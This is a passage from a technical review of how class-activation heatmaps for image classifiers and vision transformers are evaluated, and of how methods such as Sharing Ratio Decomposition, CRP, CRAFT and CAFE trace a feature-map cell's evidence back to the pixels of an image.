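Draelos and Carin argue that IoU should never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful heatmap marks the tracks and gets a low score. In their own results on the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM had a higher average IoU than HiResCAM (31.8% vs 29.1%), although HiResCAM matches that network's calculation exactly. They suspect that Grad-CAM scores higher because its heatmaps cover more of the object.

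IoU is still useful for judging a classifier once a faithful map is available. A low value then suggests that the classifier relies on the background.

Some measures give wider maps higher scores. *Soft-CAM* (2025) defines activation sensitivity as the share of annotated pixels with any positive score, so a map that is slightly positive everywhere would get 100%. The enlargement method alone can change this figure. If one cell of a 14×14 grid is positive and lies at the centre of a 32×32-pixel lesion, nearest-neighbour enlargement covers 25% of the lesion and bilinear enlargement covers all of it. *Soft-CAM* pairs this measure with activation precision, the share of positive scores that fall inside the annotation, which is lower when the map spreads beyond the lesion.

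### Scores based on masking

Masking tests use the classifier's response instead of human annotations, but masked images differ from the training images, and their artificial edges can change the prediction. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that results depend on the size of the masked patches, what replaces them, and whether the test uses the predicted or the true class. More realistic replacements for the missing pixels reduce the problem. Retraining the network on masked images also reduces the mismatch, but the test then examines a different network.

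A large drop in confidence is hard to interpret. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports an average drop of 97.40% when the classifier sees only the region marked by Grad-CAM++. The study concludes that this sharper map is less faithful because it leaves out context that the network uses, but a hand reduced to a small patch is also an unfamiliar image, which could also lower confidence. Grad-CAM did best in the same study when pixels were deleted or restored in order of their scores. Those tests are better evidence because they depend on how a map ranks the pixels and not on how much area it covers.

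Wide maps can score better whether a test keeps the highlighted region or hides it. Hasany and colleagues kept every pixel above a threshold of 0.2. In their examples, maps based on the maximum gradient in each window kept more of the image than maps based on averages, and preserved the network's output better.

The test in *Region-CAM* (2025) hides every pixel above 85% of the map's maximum, and a larger fall in accuracy means a better score. If only one cell on VGG-16's 14×14 grid were positive, the test would hide 12 pixels with bilinear enlargement and about 1,085 with Gaussian upsampling. Hiding more pixels would probably lower accuracy more, so Gaussian upsampling would probably score better even though the coarse heatmap is the same. Real maps have many positive cells, so the difference would usually be smaller.

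The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found no consistent ranking of CAM methods by faithfulness across networks and settings.

### The concept location metric

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) measured whether heatmaps for concepts such as "grey leg" fall on the right part of a bird. They examined a post-hoc concept bottleneck model built on a ResNet-18. The model scores an image's similarity to each of a set of named concepts and predicts the species from these scores.

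For each concept, they weighted the channels of the last feature map and summed them, as in CAM. They enlarged the result with a plain resizing function, but did not name the type of interpolation, and selected a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels. The concept location metric is the percentage of cases in which this region contains the annotated centre of the body part. The table gives results for the most important concept in each image.

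| Region | Contains the body part | Expected from random placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 3/12 of the image | 33.4% | 25.0% |
| 6/12 of the image | 59.0% | 50.0% |

The maps are only slightly better than chance. Averaging the gradients can't be the reason, because the model computes each concept's value from channel averages and fixed weights, so the coarse heatmap shows each cell's exact contribution, as in CAM.

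The projection can affect the result by changing the region's position, but not its size, which is fixed. If the images had 224×224 pixels and the function placed each cell at the centre of its tile, the map would be 15.5 pixels too far right and 15.5 pixels too low, as for ResNet-50. This shift would replace 42% of the area of a square covering 1/12 of the image, which is about 65 pixels wide, and 19% of the area of a square covering half of the image. Correcting the shift could raise or lower the score, and Aysel and colleagues did not test other projections.

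The concepts themselves are a more likely cause of most misses. The model learns each concept from images labelled only as containing it or not, so it can use anything that tends to occur with it. In one example, the map for "grey leg" covered the bird's whole body. Aysel and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmaps may not locate concepts correctly, and that they had to guess which body part some concepts belonged to.

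### Testing cells first, then pixels

The two kinds of error can be separated by testing the coarse heatmap before the overlay:

1. Run the image through the network once and store the feature map and the coarse heatmap.
2. Replace the activations of one cell with typical values, such as each channel's average over many images. Run only the later layers and record the change in the class score. A 14×14 grid needs 196 such runs.
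3. Compare these changes with the coarse heatmap. If a high-scoring cell has no effect, or an influential one has a low score, suspect the weights.
4. If the two agree, choose a high-scoring cell and change small parts of the image, using realistic replacements. Recompute the cell's score with the original channel weights, so that only its activations can change it.
5. Compare the influential pixels with the cell's footprint. Influential pixels outside it mean that the footprint is too small or misplaced, and large areas without influence inside it mean that it is too wide.
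6. Change the same pixels again and record the class score, since other cells may carry the same information.

If the network ends in one fully connected layer and the replacement values are zero, the change in step 2 equals the cell's HiResCAM score. In other networks, replacing groups of cells as well as single cells reduces the risk of missing two cells that are each sufficient for the prediction.

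On the masked VGG network, step 2 would expose Grad-CAM's error by showing that no cell in the lower nine rows affects the class score. HiResCAM would pass step 2 because it assigns those cells zero, but step 4 could reveal influential pixels just below row 87, where HiResCAM's enlarged map is blank.

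## Tracing a cell back to the pixels of one image

Changing small parts of an image and recomputing a cell's score shows which pixels influenced the cell, but it takes a separate run for each part. It is faster to trace the cell's activations back through the network and divide them among the pixels. This gives the cell's instance-specific effective receptive field, a map of scores over the pixels of one image. Unlike a bilinear tent, a painted field or a Gaussian, this map can have a different shape for each cell and image.

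Prototypical Relevance Propagation traces the single best-matching cell of a prototype network back to the pixels of an image. Projecting a class heatmap requires a pixel map for every cell with a positive score. *Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) introduced Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD) for this purpose, and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) extended the approach to vision transformers.

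### Sharing Ratio Decomposition

SRD treats all the channels of a cell as one vector. Most other tracing methods handle each channel's activation separately, but Han and colleagues argue that channels encode visual features jointly, so a single channel's value means little on its own. The method works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activations.
2. Split each cell's vector into contributions from the cells beneath its kernel.
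3. Convert these contributions into shares that add up to 1.
4. Build the cell's pixel map by adding the maps of the lower cells, each multiplied by its share. At the bottom of the network, the map of a pixel is the pixel itself.
5. At the last convolutional layer, multiply each cell's map by the cell's class score and add up the results.

Write $v_j$ for the vector of cell $j$ and $\hat v_{i\to j}$ for the contribution from lower cell $i$. The share of cell $i$ is a normalised inner product:

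$$\mu_{i\to j}=\frac{\hat v_{i\to j}\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}.$$

A contribution that points in the same direction as $v_j$ and is half as long has a share of 0.5. One at a right angle to $v_j$ has a share of zero, and one that points the opposite way has a negative share. The shares add up to 1 because the contributions add up to $v_j$.

In a convolutional layer, a lower cell's contribution is its vector multiplied by the kernel weights, plus a share of the bias that is larger for longer vectors. In max-pooling, a cell contributes only the channels in which it had the largest activation. Where a skip connection joins two routes, SRD adds the maps from both.

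A pixel's score in the final map is a sum over all paths from the pixel to the cell, and each path contributes the product of the shares along it. The average effective receptive field comes from the same kind of sum, but here the weights depend on the image. If all shares within a layer were equal, every image would give the same nearly Gaussian map.

The class scores in step 5 come from Grad-CAM. SRD takes a cell's score before the ReLU, subtracts the cell's average score over all classes and sets negative results to zero. A cell that scores 3 for "dog" and 2.5 on average gets a weight of 0.5. In VGG-16, these scores contain the error from averaging gradients, so SRD can trace a cell that the network ignored back to pixels that had no effect on the class score. ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem because its gradients are the same at every position.

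### A two-layer example

In this example, a row of three pixels has the values 2, 1 and 3. The first layer's kernel covers two pixels and outputs two channels. It adds the left pixel to the first channel only and the right pixel to both channels. Applying it along the row gives two cells, A and B.

The second layer has one cell, C. It copies A's vector and then adds the difference between B's two activations to both channels. There are no biases, and all activations are positive, so a ReLU changes nothing.

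| Cell | Left contribution | Right contribution | Vector | Left share | Right share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) from pixel 1 | (1, 1) from pixel 2 | (3, 1) | 6/10 = 0.6 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| B | (1, 0) from pixel 2 | (3, 3) from pixel 3 | (4, 3) | 4/25 = 0.16 | 21/25 = 0.84 |
| C | (3, 1) from A | (1, 1) from B | (4, 2) | 14/20 = 0.7 | 6/20 = 0.3 |

Multiplying the shares gives C's pixel map:

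- Pixel 1: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- Pixel 2: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.16 ≈ 0.33
- Pixel 3: 0.3 × 0.84 ≈ 0.25

If pixel 1 were 0 instead of 2, the map would be 0, 0.58 and 0.42, but the theoretical receptive field would be the same.

Suppose C has a class score of 2. A neighbouring cell has a class score of 1 and a map of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 over pixels 2 to 4. The heatmap is the sum of the two cells' maps, each multiplied by its class score, which gives 0.84, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.50 for pixels 1 to 4. These values add up to 3, the total of the two class scores.

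In this example, SRD gives pixel 3 a quarter of the credit, even though changing that pixel from 3 to 0 would leave C unchanged. C's first channel equals pixel 1 plus twice pixel 2, and its second channel equals twice pixel 2. Pixel 3 cancels out because it raises both of B's activations equally and C uses only their difference.

SRD makes this error because it divides B's share according to B's whole vector, regardless of which part the next layer used. Tracing each channel separately, as the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does, would give the three pixels 40%, 60% and 0%.

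Han and colleagues compared SRD with this channel-by-channel version on photographs and found that the channel-by-channel maps were very noisy. But a clean map is not necessarily more faithful, and the example shows that grouping the channels can hide a cancellation.

### Activations that the ReLU sets to zero

SRD computes its shares from the values before the ReLU. Gradients do not pass through a channel that the ReLU has set to zero, so a gradient-based map gives no credit to pixels that switched the channel off. Han and colleagues argue that these channels also carry information.

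They tested this by running each image normally and recording which activations were on and which positions won in max-pooling. They then replaced the image with zeros but kept the recorded pattern. The biases still produced activations, and VGG-16 classified 57.5% of images correctly, compared with 69.8% normally. For ResNet-50, the figures were 56.9% and 74.4%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

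The result shows that the on–off pattern contains much of the information about the class, but not that the size of a negative value matters, although SRD's shares depend on that size. Suppose one pixel contributes (3, 0) to a cell and another contributes (0, −4). The cell's vector is (3, −4), and the shares are 36% and 64%. If the second pixel contributed (0, −1) instead, the shares would be 90% and 10%. The ReLU passes on (3, 0) in both cases, so the later layers receive the same input.

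### Fidelity, stability and localisation

Han and colleagues tested SRD on 752 ImageNet photographs with object outlines. They stopped the tracing at three points, giving maps of 7×7 cells, 28×28 cells or individual pixels. They used bilinear interpolation to enlarge the two coarser kinds of map.

Fidelity measures how well a map predicts the effect of removing pixels. The test sets 200 random pixels, about 0.4% of the image, to zero and compares the fall in the class score with the sum of those pixels' map scores. Fidelity is the correlation between these two values over many random selections. Stability measures how much the map changes when random noise is added to the image, so a lower value is better.

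| Method | Resolution | Fidelity, VGG-16 | Fidelity, ResNet-50 | Stability, VGG-16 | Stability, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 7×7 | 0.175 | 0.128 | 0.583 | 0.757 |
| SRD | 7×7 | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.595 | 0.600 |
| LayerCAM | 28×28 | 0.199 | 0.135 | 0.423 | 0.486 |
| SRD | 28×28 | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.406 | 0.375 |
| Guided backpropagation | Pixels | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
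| FullGrad | Pixels | 0.107 | 0.123 | 0.203 | 0.689 |
| SRD | Pixels | 0.069 | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

Tracing part of the way improved fidelity. The 28×28 version of SRD had the highest fidelity of all methods on both networks, although its lead over LayerCAM was small. When SRD traced all the way to the pixels, its fidelity fell well below Grad-CAM's. It was also lower than that of FullGrad, which combines gradients at the input with gradients for the biases of every layer.

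The test may be unfair to fine maps, because 200 random pixels will often miss the few bright pixels in a sparse map, whereas a smooth map gives useful scores almost everywhere. But even the best correlation, 0.206, accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the class score, so no method predicted these effects well.

The stability results also depend heavily on resolution. Pixel-level SRD changed far less than Grad-CAM, but at 7×7 on VGG-16 it was slightly less stable. Resolution probably matters because all maps have the same maximum, so a map with only a few bright pixels has less total score that can change. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, was almost as stable as pixel-level SRD but had very low fidelity.

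On ResNet-50, 57.6% of the positive score in the pixel-level SRD map lay on the object, compared with 42.4% for Grad-CAM. The 7×7 version of SRD already reached 54.4%, so most of this gain came before the tracing. On VGG-16, SRD's 7×7 maps did no better than Grad-CAM's, but tracing to the pixels raised the figure from 42.4% to 56.1%. Like IoU, these figures measure agreement with outlines, not faithfulness.

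Kim, Han and Kwak's 2026 paper gives the same figures, so it is not a second test. Neither paper compares SRD with Gaussian upsampling. That comparison would show whether tracing a cell separately for each image improves on using a fixed footprint of measured width.

### Deliberate attempts to change the map

Han and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could manipulate the explanation. For 100 pairs of images, they searched for small changes to the first image that would make its map resemble the second image's map while keeping VGG-16's output nearly the same. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

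SRD's maps stayed closer to the originals than those of five other pixel-level methods, including guided backpropagation and a version of LRP, but the comparison did not include Grad-CAM. Han and colleagues gave every cell in the last layer a weight of 1 to exclude the influence of the Grad-CAM scores, so the test covers only the tracing. An attack on the class scores might still change the full heatmap.

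Resistance to attack is useful, but it does not show that the map is correct, because a map that never changed would be robust but uninformative.

### Cropping examples with Concept Relevance Propagation

Tracing can also show what a single channel responds to. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) extends LRP to do this. LRP passes the class score down in proportion to each activation's contribution, so two activations that contribute 6 and 2 to a value with a relevance of 4 receive 3 and 1. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) does the same but blocks all channels except the chosen one at a given layer, which produces a pixel map of that channel's part in the prediction.

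To interpret the channel, CRP selects example images in which the channel contributed most to the prediction. This differs from selecting images with the highest activations, because later layers may not use a strong activation. In one ResNet layer, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.111 between the cells' average activation and their average relevance.

CRP then crops each example around the most relevant cell, using a special version of LRP that ignores the weights and activations:

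1. Give the chosen cell a relevance of 1 and all others zero.
2. Divide the relevance equally among all connected cells in the layer below, and repeat this down to the pixels.
3. Draw a box around the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold.

Every connected pixel receives some relevance, and pixels with more paths usually receive more. With a threshold of zero, the box therefore contains the whole theoretical receptive field, which Achtibat and colleagues describe as an upper bound on the size of the concept. A higher threshold cuts off the edges, where few paths begin.

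Cropping alone may not exclude much of the image. In one of their examples, a central cell's theoretical field covers 77% of the image for a "fur" channel in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. CRP therefore also uses the channel's pixel map to hide parts of the crop that contributed little. This second step depends on the image, unlike the crop, which depends only on the architecture and the cell's position.

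*When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) uses the same kind of receptive-field information to locate concepts in example images, and a human expert then names them. If the crop is too large, the expert may name something near the concept instead.

### Pixel maps for concepts in CRAFT

CRAFT looks for concepts that combine several channels. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, apply it to all images that the network assigns to one class, including misclassified ones:

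1. Cut the images into random crops, enlarge the crops to the normal input size and run them through the network.
2. Average each channel over all cells, which gives one vector of activations per crop.
3. Find a small set of concept vectors whose weighted sums reproduce the crops' vectors as closely as possible. Neither the concept vectors nor the weights can be negative.
4. For a new image, find the non-negative weights that best reproduce its activations.

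A ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT identified concepts that Fel and colleagues interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in photographs of people shovelling.

Locating a concept requires knowing how its weight changes with the activations, which is easy to calculate for a single concept vector. If the vector is (3, 4) and the activations are (6, 8), the best weight is 2. Raising the first activation to 7 changes the best weight to 53/25 = 2.12, so the gradient with respect to that activation is 0.12.

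With several concepts and non-negative weights, there is usually no such simple formula, because the weights come from solving an optimisation problem. CRAFT uses implicit differentiation to calculate how the optimal weights change when the activations change slightly. Each concept's weight then has gradients, as a class score does, so standard heatmap methods can explain it.

Fel and colleagues use Grad-CAM for some of the concept maps in CRAFT. These maps still start as a coarse grid that must be projected onto the image, so CRAFT changes what the heatmap explains but does not identify where a cell's evidence came from. A method that scores pixels directly would not need to enlarge a grid.

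In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) criticise CRAFT for assigning meanings indirectly, through square regions and interpolation. They take one cell from each of 50,000 images, label each cell with its traced pixel map, and group cells with similar vectors. In one group from ResNet-50, the most typical example was a girl's head, although the concept was also relevant to the junco, a bird. The other examples and their maps suggested that the group represented round heads in general.

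### Why token grids can mislead

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token, and the tokens form a grid like a convolutional feature map. Self-attention mixes a weighted average of information from all the tokens into each one. If the average for the top-left token gives the bottom-right token a weight of 0.8, most of the information mixed in comes from the opposite corner of the image, but enlarging the token grid would still colour the top-left corner.

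In a convolutional network, the theoretical receptive field at least limits this error in early layers. Attention removes that limit, starting at the first layer. On average, a token may still depend most on its surroundings, as in the measurements for DeiT-S, but an exception in one image cannot be detected from an average field.

Heatmap software often uses token grids anyway. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) train an extra branch of a classifier to recognise concepts described in words, and locate each concept with the Grad-CAM formula. For the transformer ViT-B/16, they reshape the tokens into a grid and treat them as activation maps. A 224×224-pixel image gives 14×14 cells, the same as VGG-16, so the overlays look equally precise.

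Kuroki and Yamasaki evaluate concept regions by comparing them with annotated objects, parts, colours and materials. A good match shows that the coloured tokens lie over the concept, but not that the information in those tokens came from the patches beneath them.

Most vision transformers also have a class token, which collects information from the whole image and has no patch of its own. A feature found only in this token has no place on the grid, so interpolation cannot show where it came from.

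### Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation

Kim, Han and Kwak address this problem for features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each token as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature represents one recognisable thing.

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. This fails when the activations are scattered. For a feature that Kim, Han and Kwak call "Despair", the most active token lay on an irrelevant background patch. Their method, Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE), instead traces the activation back to the input, and the resulting map highlighted spilled pills.

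CAFE does not use SRD for transformers. It uses AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention, and works as follows:

1. Choose a feature and find images that activate it strongly.
2. Start with the feature's activation and trace it back through the sparse autoencoder.
3. Continue through the transformer's layers to the image patches.
4. Combine each patch's scores across channels into one number, and highlight the patches with the highest totals.

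For a class-token feature labelled "Green Image", CAFE highlighted green regions throughout the photographs. For another feature, it highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in a second, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim, Han and Kwak interpret this feature as "three", though its most active patches had shown no clear pattern.

They also ran an insertion test on CLIP ViT-L/14, a large transformer trained to match images with text. The test starts with a blank image, adds patches in order of their scores and measures how quickly the feature's activation returns. Adding patches in CAFE's order generally restored the activation faster than adding the most active patches first. AttnLRP gave the best results, followed closely by integrated gradients, which averages gradients as the image changes gradually from blank to complete.

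This is evidence that the traced patches matter more to the feature than the patches under its most active tokens. It is weaker evidence that the maps are complete, because a blank image with a few inserted patches is an unusual input. The examples also depend on human interpretation, since three objects in three photographs fit the label "three" but could also fit a feature for small groups.

Scattered features were rare in the early layers, where they occurred mostly in the class token, and became more common in later layers. Attention can therefore mix distant patches from the start, but in this model the practical risk was greatest near the output, where the tokens for class heatmaps are usually taken.

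### Computation and the choice of rule

Tracing a whole class heatmap takes much less computation than tracing every cell separately. SRD can carry the class scores down to the pixels in one backward pass, and Han and colleagues prove that this gives the same heatmap as building all the cell maps first. CRP also needs only one backward pass for a chosen set of channels.

Keeping a separate map for every cell takes more memory. For VGG-16's 14×14 grid, 196 maps of 224×224 pixels contain about 10 million numbers. A 56×56 grid requires 157 million, although most are zero because the theoretical receptive fields at that layer are small. Neither SRD paper reports running times. CAFE also needs a trained sparse autoencoder for each layer, and Kim, Han and Kwak trained each of theirs on 500 million patches.

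The result depends on the tracing rule, as the three-pixel example showed. Even a single rule can produce different rankings, depending on how it combines the channels. Kim, Han and Kwak give an example where one source has channel scores of 1 and −1 and another has 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the scores gives 0 and 0.8, so the second source ranks higher. Adding their absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, so the first source ranks higher.

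They use this example to argue for SRD, which needs no such choice. But their transformer version takes the square root of the sum of squares, which gives 1.41 for the first source and 0.57 for the second, so the first ranks higher even though its positive and negative scores cancel. This measure also removes the sign, so a patch that lowered the feature's activation can look like evidence for the feature.

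### No ground truth for a cell's sources

Han and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for such explanations. Researchers can measure how a cell changes when they alter certain pixels, but these measurements do not always determine how to divide the credit among the pixels. Suppose a cell computes max(0, p + q − 1) from two pixels p and q, both equal to 1. The cell's value is 1, and setting either pixel to 0 reduces it to 0, so the two effects add up to 200% of its activation. A rule that requires shares to total 100% might give each pixel half, but this division is a convention.

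Max-pooling causes the opposite problem. If two pixels tie for the maximum, removing either one does not change the pooled value, but SRD gives all the credit to whichever position the software recorded.

Some errors are still detectable. A traced map is wrong if it credits a pixel, such as pixel 3 in the example, whose value can change freely without affecting the cell. Kim, Han and Kwak describe their maps as plausible explanations and do not claim to have formally identified causes.
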